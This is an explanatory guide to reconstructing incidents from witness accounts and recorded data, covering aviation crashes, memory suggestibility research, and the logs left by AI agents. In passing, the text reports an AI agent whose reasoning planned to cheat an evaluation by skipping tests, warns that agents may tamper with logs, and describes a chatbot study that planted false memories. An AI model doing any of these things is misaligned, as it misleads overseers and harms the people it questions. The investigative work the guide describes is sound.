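# Reconstructing incidents from testimony and logs: how investigators check changing accounts against recorded data

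## Accounts, records and why they disagree

Incident reconstruction means establishing what happened in an accident or system failure. Investigators use people's accounts and the data that instruments and computer systems recorded at the time. The two often conflict, and people often change their accounts as an inquiry goes on. Courts and air accident bodies have long dealt with this. Companies now face the problem in a new form, because AI systems that act on their own take part in incidents and can also answer questions about them.

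An *account* is what a person, an organisation or an AI agent says happened. A *record* is data that an instrument or system wrote at the time of the events, such as the altitude trace from a flight recorder. A *log* is a record that lists entries, usually one line per event with a time beside it. These terms do not rank the sources by reliability, since a record can be wrong where an account is right.

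### What each kind of evidence can show

New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) sorts its evidence into four categories: people, machine, environment and mission. Under "people", TAIC's *Evidence gathering and analysis* lists what those involved "knew, thought, experienced, and did". A record shows what a sensor measured and when, which may include some of what people did. Investigators usually have to learn about intention, attention and anything the sensors didn't cover from someone who was there.

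The crash of Air India Flight 171 shows that recorded data can time an event precisely without establishing its cause. The aircraft came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, and 260 people died. India's accident bureau published a preliminary report a month later. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), both engine fuel switches went from RUN to CUTOFF one second apart, about three seconds after the aircraft left the ground. The preliminary report did not determine whether a person, a mechanical failure or an electronic fault moved them.

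The cockpit voice recorder preserved a pilot's own account. In the bureau's paraphrase, quoted in TRT World's *Air India jet fuel cut off moments before crash that killed 260*, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The recording establishes that a pilot said this, but not that it was true. The Hindustan Times article takes the exchange to suggest that the cut-off may have been unintentional. That inference seems too strong, since a pilot who had moved the switches on purpose might also have denied it. Both pilots died, so investigators cannot question them. In August 2026 there was still no full report, though the German aviation site aero.de wrote in *Indien* (2026) that India had moved some way from one hypothesis, that the switches malfunctioned. Ruling out a malfunction would leave fewer possible explanations, but it would not show why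 the fuel was cut off.

### Statement versions and the questions behind them

Most witnesses give their account more than once. A *statement version* is one dated form of an account, kept together with the questions that produced it, and an *amendment* is any addition, removal or change between two versions. The questions belong in the file because a question can introduce details into the answer. A *leading question* contains or presupposes the answer.

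Under Australia's Evidence Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), a question is leading if it directly or indirectly suggests a particular answer, or if it assumes a disputed fact on which the witness has not yet given evidence. The second condition also covers questions that sound open. CLIC's *Examination in chief*, a Hong Kong guide to court procedure, gives the example "what vehicle were you driving last night?" The question can't be answered yes or no, but it assumes that the witness was driving.

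The inquiry into American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in a residential part of New York on 12 November 2001, shows the problem with witness summaries that leave out the interviewer's questions. FBI agents and local police canvassed the neighbourhood and summarised what people told them, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then had to reconcile the summaries. The NTSB's *Witness Group Factual Report* (2002) describes typical conflicts between summaries for the same witness. An FBI summary might have the left engine falling off and a police summary the right, or one might describe a part separating and the other no separation. The summaries alone don't show whether the witness changed the story, an interviewer misheard it, or the two interviewers asked different questions.

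The board ranked the versions of a witness's account, putting the witness's own written statement first, then an interview by the board's own witness group, then the FBI and police summaries. This order is sensible, but the board collected written statements largely by questionnaire, which it mailed between nine days and eight weeks after the crash. The version it preferred could therefore have been written weeks after the one it set aside.

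### Why accounts go wrong

*Limited viewpoint* is the most innocent cause of disagreement. Of the 354 people the NTSB counted as witnesses to Flight 587, 198 (56%) reported fire on the aircraft in flight and 77 (22%) specifically reported none. Of those who reported fire, 83 put it on the fuselage, 31 on the left wing, 20 on the right wing, and others on the engines or the tail. A woman three blocks from the crash site watched the left engine fall off and saw no smoke or flames, while a driver nearly two miles away saw the aircraft covered in fire from the wings back.

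Both may have described honestly what they saw. Each was watching from one direction for a matter of seconds, and the NTSB's tally does not put the observations in time order. The NTSB eventually found that people who reported fire had most likely seen burning fuel as it first escaped, or the effects of compressor surges, which are disruptions of the airflow inside an engine. This finding appears in *AA587 findings* (2022), published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The NTSB determined that the crash was caused by the upright tail fin breaking off under loads from the first officer's rudder pedal inputs. Only 39 of the 354 witnesses reported anything coming off the tail, so relying on the majority account would have led investigators to conclude that the aeroplane was on fire and to miss the cause.

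*Memory change* does not require dishonesty either. Detail fades, and later conversations, news coverage and the witness's own retellings can fill the gaps without the witness noticing. *Suggestion* is memory change caused by an interviewer. The State Bar of Michigan warns that leading questions may supply "a false memory for the witness", an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments. Even careful questions give the witness some information. The Flight 587 questionnaire included an open question about any indications of smoke or fire, from which every recipient could tell that investigators were considering fire.

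People also protect themselves by leaving out or reshaping whatever might lose them a job or licence or get them prosecuted, and organisations do the same on a larger scale. New Zealand law is meant to weaken this motive so that people will speak frankly. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) tells potential witnesses that nobody may use its evidence in regulatory, criminal or civil proceedings, except at a coroner's inquest. This protection presumably does less to stop people changing their accounts out of shame or loyalty to colleagues.

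### Why records go wrong

Inaccurate clocks are the most common problem. Each device keeps its own time, so two logs can record the same event minutes apart or show two events in the wrong order. Investigators correct for this by measuring the difference between the clocks.

Sometimes an entry is missing because the system's designers did not think anyone would want it, so the system never wrote it. Other entries are written but later deleted or lost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected violations of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. An investigator who arrives in the sixth week may therefore find no entries, and can conclude very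 little from that. A missing entry is evidence that an event did not happen only if the system would have recorded the event and kept the entry.

*Faulty instruments* are more misleading, because even a complete and well-kept record can be false. In January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. According to *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026), the helicopter's barometric altimeter, which works out height from air pressure, indicated 200 feet, the approved height for that stretch of the route. The helicopter was actually at 278 feet, as shown by its radio altimeter, which times a signal reflected from the ground.

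When the NTSB tested three other Black Hawks on the ground with the engine off, their barometric altimeters were off by 29 to 45 feet, which is within the accepted tolerance. With the rotor blades turning, they read 80 to 100 feet too low. Investigators believe that air pushed down by the blades raised the pressure at the vents that feed the instrument. An altimeter that passes inspection can therefore still be wrong in use. A crew member who reported a reading of 200 feet from such an altimeter would have given an honest account that matched the instrument, even though the helicopter was higher than that.

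The last ordinary cause of disagreement is *falsified entries*. Any person or program with permission to write to a log may be able to add, alter or delete entries, and a forged entry can look the same as a true one.

A sound recording is a record, but a transcript of it is partly an account by whoever listened. After an Air New Zealand aircraft hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, the official accident report printed a transcript of the cockpit voice recording. According to erebus.co.nz, a website about the disaster, this transcript differed in 55 ways from the version that a specially trained and supervised team had prepared. According to the site's *The Process*, listeners should treat a passage as unintelligible if they significantly disagree about it or if none of them can make it out.

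### What an AI agent leaves behind

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an *AI agent* carries out tasks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that operates autonomously to achieve goals, decides for itself how to proceed, and uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many current agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text.

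The model can act on outside software only by writing a *tool call*, an instruction to do something such as run a command on a server. Surrounding software, called the scaffold, executes the instruction and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then writes the next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. These actions have real effects. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

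The *transcript* is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Not every transcript includes it, since access depends on the model and the set-up, as Dubois and colleagues note. It can be the most revealing part of a transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that intent often appears there before the agent acts on it. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code.

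They also caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Like the cockpit voice recording, the chain of thought is therefore both a record and an account. It records what the model wrote at that moment, including the model's account of its own purposes. An agent's *self-report*, its answer when someone asks it afterwards what it did or why, is weaker evidence still. The model composes that answer after the event, and such explanations are often wrong.

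### The database case

The following case is invented. A company loses its customer database one night. A human operator and an AI agent both had access to it. The agent runs on a platform that can ask the operator to approve an action by clicking on the screen. The investigator has this to work with:

| Source | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Server log | Record | Deletion of the database at 02:30:00 |
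| Agent platform's log | Record | Operator's approval at 02:30:30; no entry for a warning on the screen |
| Operator's first statement | Account | No mention of a warning |
| Operator's second statement | Account | To the question "How long was the warning up before you clicked?", the answer "a few seconds" |
| Operator's third statement | Account | Given after the operator had viewed the logs |
| Agent's self-report | Account | When accused, the agent says that it acted without approval |

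The recorded times and the agent's confession do not establish what happened. The deletion is recorded thirty seconds before the approval, but the two times come from separate logs and perhaps separate clocks. If the platform's clock ran more than thirty seconds ahead of the server's, the approval came first. The deletion time also does not show who gave the command, since both had access. The agent confessed after an accusation, and it might have produced the same sentence whether or not it was true.

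Whether there was a warning is no easier to establish. The operator first mentions one in the second statement, after a question that assumes both a warning and a click. The operator may have remembered it once prompted, or may have accepted it from the interviewer and added a duration. The first statement does not settle this, because failing to mention a warning is different from denying one. The gap in the platform's log does not settle it either, until somebody finds out whether the platform logs the warnings it displays. The operator had seen the logs by the third statement, so any agreement between that statement and the logs would count for little.

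The investigator first secures copies of both logs and the agent's transcript, since these can vanish or change, and puts their times on one clock. Any further witnesses then give a first account, and the investigator doesn't mention a warning unless the witness has. Next, the investigator compares the operator's three statements amendment by amendment and tests each separate claim against the records. They then question the agent without accusing it and reconstruct its actions from whatever the logs still hold. Finally, they publish the findings in a form that others can check and the investigator can correct.

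## Securing the records and putting them on one clock

Investigators copy records before they know which ones matter, because automatic deletion goes on after an incident unless somebody changes the setting.

In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes incidents in which employees had used AI tools without their employer's approval. In her experience, the first records to disappear are firewall logs of outgoing connections to AI platforms. These logs are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when, but they are frequently gone before her team arrives. Wityak gives no figures, and her company sells this kind of help. Still, asking for the logs to be kept takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it on the first day.

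### Listing and copying the records

The investigator first lists every system that could have recorded the event. For aviation, *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) names crash-protected flight recorders, the quick access recorders that some aircraft also carry, the internal memory of aircraft equipment, recordings of air traffic control radar and radio, and recordings of the airline's own communications. Different organisations hold these records, so a search of the wreckage alone would miss several.

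In the invented database case, there may be other records besides the two logs the investigator began with. The company running the agent platform may hold the transcript, and the company that supplies the language model may hold its own copy of the inputs and outputs. A hosting company may have backups of the server. The browser history on the operator's computer may show which pages were open at half past two.

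An investigator can switch off automatic deletion on the company's own systems but has to ask the other companies to do the same. The request should state the time zone and the period wanted, with some margin on both sides, along with any identifiers that could help locate the records. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. They also recommend that developers keep logs longer than usual when an incident needs further investigation.

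It is worth asking to see a few entries from each log straight away. Wityak has had clients come back after three days to say they couldn't find a log, or had never stored it even though they thought they had.

Investigators then copy the data that will disappear soonest. If evidence exists only in a computer's working memory, anything the user does on the machine may overwrite it, so Wityak's team secures the user's device first. Restarting a machine to see whether it still works is a bad idea for the same reason.

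When copying each file, the investigator calculates its *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The investigator records the hash, the time and the name of the person who made the copy, and keeps this note where nobody who can edit the copy can reach it. Analysts work on a duplicate of the copy.

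If the hash still matches a year later, the copy has not changed. A match doesn't show whether the original was altered before it was copied, so the investigator also lists every person and program that could have altered it between the event and the copying. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that an agent may manipulate logs to hide malicious activity if somebody has programmed or compromised it to do so. In the database case, the investigator has to find out whether the agent or the operator had access to the server log as well as the database.

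The last piece of paperwork is a note of what each source would and would not have recorded, including whether the agent platform logs the warnings it displays. The investigator should write this note before comparing the logs with anyone's account, because an investigator who already favours a theory may be tempted to explain each gap in whatever way suits it.

### The records of an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence for an agent incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the surrounding software, including the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Documentation covers the exact version of the model, the changes since the previous version, and settings such as the random seed, a number that investigators may need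 to rerun the incident.

Tool information includes the version of each tool, the errors it returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it. Some of this information isn't logged anywhere. For example, the user may be the only person who knows which accounts they gave the agent access to.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for these records by studying OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and saved an image of the whole disk after each action. They then compared successive images to see which files each action had created or changed.

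| What the investigator needs | Where OpenClaw keeps it | What is missing or easily lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Configuration file and session index; the transcript also notes a change of model during a session | Earlier settings, unless a backup of the configuration survives |
| Full prompt and context | Nowhere as a single record | The exact text that the model received at each step |
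| Reasoning | Transcript | The full reasoning, if the model's provider returns only a summary |
| Tool calls and results | Transcript; runtime logs also note when each tool started and ended | Runtime log files more than 24 hours old |
| Memory files | Text files in the agent's workspace | Earlier versions of files that have since changed |
| Permissions | Configuration file and its backups | A reliable list of the tools available at a given moment |
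| Scheduled tasks and sub-agents | Task files with a history of runs; a register of sub-agents | Entries in the register, by default an hour after the sub-agent started |

The 24-hour limit on runtime logs is the most urgent problem. OpenClaw deletes old log files when its logging starts, so relaunching the program can destroy them. Investigators can use these logs to check the transcript, because each tool call has an identifier that appears in both. If a call is in the runtime log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. An investigator who arrives on the third day may have only the transcript and be unable to make this check.

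Deleted conversations are easier to recover. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and renames the transcript, but leaves the file on the disk. The investigator should therefore copy the whole folder, not just the sessions listed in the index.

The missing context is harder to deal with because OpenClaw assembles the model's input each time from instructions, memory files and the conversation so far, and doesn't keep the result. Researchers who test agents have a similar difficulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that a test, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply part of the input, which makes it hard to tell exactly what input an agent received.

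Gruber and Hilgert suggest a partial remedy, which is to rebuild earlier versions of a memory file from the transcript. The transcript keeps the content that the agent reads or edits with its own tools, but not changes that the user makes directly in the file. Pustozerova and colleagues would avoid this problem by having agents store their full context in a tamper-proof form as they run. That seems right in principle, though they consider the storage cost and the privacy risk unsolved.

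Running the agent again will not reliably fill the gaps, because it may handle the same request differently. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties. An investigator therefore has to check both places for traces of the request.

Gruber and Hilgert's inventory comes from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software was changing quickly while they worked. Other agents may keep much less. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. That study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, partly because its researchers had not looked for them and partly because AutoGen had moved away from runtime logging.

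Pustozerova and colleagues add the identity under which the agent made each tool call, since an agent may use its user's account or its own. This could decide the database case, because if the agent signed in to the server as the operator, the server log would show the operator's name whether the agent or the operator deleted the database.

### From the sensor to the investigator

Once the copies are safe, the investigator has to find out how the data may have changed on the way to the recorder, because a measurement usually passes through several devices and any of them can alter it. In ISASI Forum (2008), the magazine of the International Society of Air Safety Investigators, Michael Poole and Simon Lie describe a case in which such a change produced a false reading at a critical moment.

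On 3 January 2004 a Flash Airlines Boeing 737 crashed into the Red Sea shortly after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board. It had begun a left turn as cleared, then rolled steeply to the right. Investigators examined the *selected heading*, the compass direction that the crew dial in and the cockpit display guides them towards. For take-off it should have matched the runway heading of 220 degrees. The flight data recorder showed 360 degrees, which could have meant an unusual action by the crew or a faulty panel.

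The crew had in fact selected 220 degrees. The false value arose as follows:

1. The flight control computer sent the selected heading to a data acquisition unit 20 times a second. The unit passed one value to the recorder every 64 seconds.
2. The unit counted the incoming values to check that the computer was still sending them. Its counter ran from 0 to 255 and then started again at 0. If neither the counter nor the heading had changed since the last value it passed on, the unit treated the data as stale.
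3. In 64 seconds the unit received 64 × 20 = 1,280 values, which is exactly five times 256. The counter therefore finished on the number where it had started, and a steady heading looked stale even though every value had arrived.
4. After three such results in a row, the unit wrote an error code. The code alternated the last value received with the highest number that the field could hold, and conversion into degrees turned that number into 360.

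The fault was intermittent because the clocks in the two devices were not perfectly synchronized. Sometimes the unit counted 1,279 or 1,281 values, and then it correctly treated the data as fresh.

The evidence for this explanation is good, although Lie worked for Boeing, which built the aircraft, and so had an interest in it. The false readings also appeared in data from a sister aircraft and on earlier flights, including one where the autopilot held a heading of about 315 degrees and did not turn towards 360. They affected another setting that the computer sent 20 times a second, but not one that it sent 10 times a second, for which the count was 640 and the counter did not return to its starting number. Because the unit raised the error only when the heading had not changed, the investigators could restore the true value from the previous reading.

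The *sampling rate* limits the evidence even when every device works. If a recorder stores one value every 64 seconds, a crew could select a different heading and change it back between samples without leaving a trace. A change that appears in the data may have happened up to 64 seconds before it was recorded. *Delay* between the sensor and the recorder can make the recorded time later still. *Filtering*, which smooths a signal, can make a short, sharp movement look smaller and slower than it was. Investigators may find these figures in the manufacturer's documentation, and they can check them by running a test with a known input.

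Radio messages also have a signal path, and words can be lost along it. Before the Washington collision described earlier, the controller told the helicopter crew that the passenger jet was "circling to runway three three". According to the NTSB (2026), the helicopter's voice recorder captured the message without the word "circling" because radio reception was poor, so the crew did not receive that word. An investigator who had only the controller's words would assume that the crew had heard the full message.

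An AI agent's log depends partly on what the model's provider sends back. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning text it receives from the provider, and that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries. The user may see less than the log contains, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the final answer and keeps the reasoning and tool details out of the chat. So in the database case, a warning in the agent's transcript would not prove that the operator had seen one.

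### Matching the clocks

An *anchor event* is an event that appears in two or more sources and lets an investigator match their times. The *clock offset* is the difference between two clocks at one moment, and *drift* is the rate at which that difference grows. The method is the same for aircraft and computers:

1. Choose one clock as the reference and write down the time zone of every source. The Flash Airlines crash happened at 02:45 by universal time and 04:45 by local time, which is an easy way to be two hours wrong.
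2. Find at least two anchor events, preferably one on each side of the incident.
3. At each anchor, subtract the reference time from the other clock's time. This gives the offsets *o₁* and *o₂* at times *t₁* and *t₂*.
4. Calculate the drift, (*o₂* − *o₁*) / (*t₂* − *t₁*).
5. Convert each logged time *t* by subtracting the offset at that moment: reference time = *t* − [*o₁* + drift × (*t* − *t₁*)].
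6. Attach an error interval to the result.

One anchor gives only the offset, so investigators need two to calculate the drift as well. This calculation assumes that the drift was steady, which a third anchor can test. If investigators expect an offset of 45 seconds at the third anchor, based on the first two, but find 20 in the logs, a clock was probably reset between anchors. Investigators can also create an anchor when they collect a device, by recording its displayed time alongside the time on a reliable clock.

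An AI agent's tool calls are useful for aligning clocks because the agent's platform and the server may both log them. Suppose the platform sent a command at 10:00:05 and received the result at 10:00:09, both by its own clock, and the server logged the command at 10:00:02. The server must have handled the command between those two events, so the platform's clock was 3 to 7 seconds ahead of the server's, or 5 seconds, plus or minus 2. A quicker exchange would give a narrower range.

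The error also depends on where the anchors are. If the offsets at two anchors are each accurate to within 1 second and the drift is steady, any offset calculated for a time between them is also accurate to within 1 second. The error grows outside that interval. If the anchors are an hour apart, the offset calculated for eight hours after the second one could be wrong by up to 17 seconds. Investigators therefore want anchors on both sides of the event.

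Air accident investigators do this routinely to match the cockpit voice recorder to the flight data recorder. Gregor (2013), in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*, gives the procedure for Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Both recorders capture the moment a pilot presses the button to transmit by radio. The NTSB's specialists used several of these button presses as anchors and placed the other sounds between them by linear interpolation, the straight-line calculation in step 5.

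The two recordings then agreed to within 0.2 seconds, which is the margin that applies when investigators compare a pilot's words with the aircraft's movements. Local time was accurate only to within 1 second, so that larger margin applies when they compare either recording with a source outside the aircraft that keeps local time. The transcript prints times to a tenth of a second, which is finer than either margin, so a printed difference of a tenth does not establish that a pilot spoke before a control moved.

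The report gives the length of the recording as 2 hours, 2 minutes and 45 seconds, but the listed start and end times are about 2 hours, 5 minutes and 33 seconds apart. The discrepancy of about 2 minutes and 48 seconds may come from a mistake in one of the numbers, but it is far larger than the stated error. Subtracting the start time from the end time is enough to reveal it.

A collision between two aircraft involves more sources. After the Washington accident, investigators first matched the jet's flight data recorder to ADS-B, the position signal that aircraft broadcast, according to the NTSB briefing transcribed in Rev's *D.C. Crash Update*. By 3 February 2025, they were synchronising both aircraft's recorders with air traffic control's radio and radar data, according to Flightradar24's *PSA Airlines CRJ 700 collides with US military helicopter in Washington DC* (2025). Timing errors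 add up when records are matched in sequence. If one recorder matches a second to within 0.2 seconds, and the second matches the radar to within 1 second, the first matches the radar only to within 1.2 seconds.

Agent incidents can involve many machines working in parallel. Pustozerova and colleagues list delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical difficulties of reporting these incidents.

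### The clocks in the database case

In the invented case, the agent platform tests its connection to the server every hour, and both systems log each test. One test before the deletion and one after it serve as anchor events.

| Anchor event | Server clock | Platform clock | Platform ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First connection test | 02:00:00 | 02:00:42 | 42 seconds |
| Second connection test | 03:00:00 | 03:00:48 | 48 seconds |

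The platform's clock gained 6 seconds in an hour, so at 02:30 it was about 45 seconds ahead of the server's. The raw logs show the operator's approval at 02:30:30 on the platform, 30 seconds after the deletion at 02:30:00 on the server. Subtracting 45 seconds puts the approval at about 02:29:45 by the server's clock, about 15 seconds before the deletion.

Both logs record only whole seconds, so a time printed as 02:00:42 could be anything up to 02:00:43. Each offset could therefore be wrong by almost a second, and the approval's own time by almost another. Allowing 2 seconds either side of the approval and 1 second either side of the deletion covers these errors. The approval then falls between 02:29:43 and 02:29:47, and the deletion between 02:29:59 and 02:30:01, so the approval came at least 12 seconds before the deletion.

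The order becomes uncertain when the two errors add up to 15 seconds or more:

| Error in approval time | Error in deletion time | Smallest possible gap | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 seconds | ±1 second | 12 seconds | Approval first |
| ±9 seconds | ±5 seconds | 1 second | Approval first |
| ±10 seconds | ±8 seconds | None; the intervals overlap | Uncertain |

The clocks alone are unlikely to produce an error that large. The deletion could have come first only if the platform's clock was less than 30 seconds ahead at the time of the approval, but it was 42 seconds ahead half an hour earlier and 48 seconds ahead half an hour later. Someone could have reset it twice within the hour, and a third anchor close to 02:30 would show whether that happened.

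A more realistic worry is that the log entries were written late. If the platform wrote its entry after the operator clicked, the click was earlier than 02:29:45 and the gap is wider. If the server writes its entry only when a deletion has finished, the agent gave the command before 02:30:00 and the gap is narrower. A large database might take more than 12 seconds to delete, in which case the agent could have given the command before the operator approved anything. The investigator can check by deleting a copy of the database on a test server and noting when the entry appears.

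## Taking a first account without shaping it

Investigators can copy a log without altering it, but questioning a witness can change the memory they are trying to preserve.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident in their own words and then answered specific questions. Nine students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Four other groups of nine each read the same question with a different verb in place of "hit".

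| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| Smashed | 40.8 |
| Collided | 39.3 |
| Bumped | 38.1 |
| Hit | 34.0 |
| Contacted | 31.8 |

The choice of verb changed the average speed estimate by 9 mph, while the real speed had little effect. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph crashes.

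A student unsure whether the cars were going 30 or 40 mph might have taken a hint from the verb without remembering the crash any differently. Loftus and Palmer therefore showed another 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident. They asked fifty how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another fifty the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, all 150 answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?", although the film showed none.

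| Question about speed | Said they saw broken glass |
|---|---|
| "Smashed" | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| "Hit" | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| None | 6 of 50 (12%) |

The "smashed" group's higher speed estimates don't seem to fully explain why more of them reported glass, though some students might have inferred it from the speed. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the students had learned from the question that the cars smashed, and that this information had then merged with what they had seen.

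Two thirds of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer, so one leading question doesn't mislead every witness. But all these students had described the accident in their own words before they read the question about speed, and doing so did not fully protect them from its influence.

In 1978 Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns applied the idea to objects. Their participants saw an accident involving a traffic sign and then received information naming a different sign. Some later reported having seen that second sign. Psychologists had named such results the *misinformation effect* by the late 1980s, according to *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025). The term means a change in a witness's memory report after exposure to false or suggestive information.

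Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using an accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Participants read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who read a statement naming the wrong traffic sign identified the correct sign less often than the control group did.

Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To test this, Wiechert and colleagues offered four possible answers instead of two and had participants bet points according to their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Some misled witnesses are therefore probably going along with a suggestion, while others can no longer report what they saw, and both give the same answer in a statement.

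*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a preprint that pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants, estimates the average misinformation effect at 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical witness who was not exposed to misinformation is more accurate than about 77% of those who were. The studies varied widely, so the average poorly predicts the effect on any one witness.

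The same analysis found no significant benefit from testing people's memory after the event, but warning them about the misinformation did help. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, also found that warnings reduced errors among 309 people who had watched four similar surveillance videos. If a witness has followed the news coverage, it is worth telling them that the coverage may be wrong.

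Experienced staff can also be vulnerable to misinformation. Loftus and colleagues describe a study in which military personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation as part of their training and were vulnerable to misinformation about it afterwards. Even an obviously false suggestion can do harm. Loftus reported in 1979 that people resist blatant errors, but Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, acknowledges that a recent attempt to replicate this failed. Repeating a suggestion increases its effect, according to *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*, so an interviewer who asks the same loaded question three times probably does more damage than one who asks it once.

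### Chatbots as interviewers

A chatbot could interview many witnesses within minutes of an incident, at any hour. The British government is interested in the idea and opened a national centre for AI in policing in June 2026, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested what a badly instructed chatbot can do to people's memories. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four equal groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car",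 although the robbers had arrived on foot.

The second group answered these questions in an online form, and the third answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The fourth group used a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4, which commented on each answer. It was instructed to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer fitted the evidence, and people who rejected it that their answer did not.

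| Group | False details accepted at once (of 5) | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Online form | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

The 36.4% is the share of the five false details that the average user accepted, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

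The extra false memories came from the feedback rather than from having a chatbot ask the questions, since results for the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from those for the form. A human interviewer could give the same feedback. The experiment doesn't show how often a language model would mislead a witness without instructions to give it. The gap also narrowed over the week because the group with no questions caught up somewhat. The memory test may have contributed, since it exposed everyone to questions about details such as the tattoo.

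*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 180 participants, used a written article in place of a crime. People who discussed the article with a misleading chatbot formed more false memories than people who read a misleading summary.

A neutral chatbot gave much better results. Dando and Adam (2025) studied 90 mock witnesses in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*. Ten minutes after the event, some witnesses gave a short account to a person, some gave one to ChatCharlie, and the rest gave none. ChatCharlie asks a set series of simple questions and stores the answers. A week later, everyone had a full interview with a human interviewer.

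| Early account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 85.2% |

The two groups that gave early accounts did not differ significantly in correct details, so most of the benefit seems to come from recalling the event early. The paper's text and table conflict on which group invented more details, so that result is best left aside.

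Language models can also write reasonable questions. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* describes an experiment with 78 children aged six to eight, in which ChatGPT wrote questions and a researcher asked them. ChatGPT asked fewer questions than the human interviewers, and the children gave less false information overall, but the amount per question did not differ. An investigator who wants to use a chatbot should probably choose one that follows a fixed script and doesn't comment on the answers, and keep the full exchange.

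### The order of the interview

The investigator separates the witnesses before anyone gives an account. Loftus and colleagues note that when people talk to each other after an event, their memories of it tend to become more alike. Agreement between them then no longer counts as independent corroboration, because either could have taken the point from the other. If witnesses have already talked, the investigator asks each of them when, with whom and about what.

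*Free recall* comes next. The witness tells the whole story without interruption, and the investigator doesn't supply missing words or names. *Potential and Capability of Eyewitness Data* (Bauer, 2024), a paper for a conference of air safety investigators, gives the same advice and recommends holding the interview as soon as possible. Bauer's company sells software for collecting witness accounts, though these recommendations don't depend on the software.

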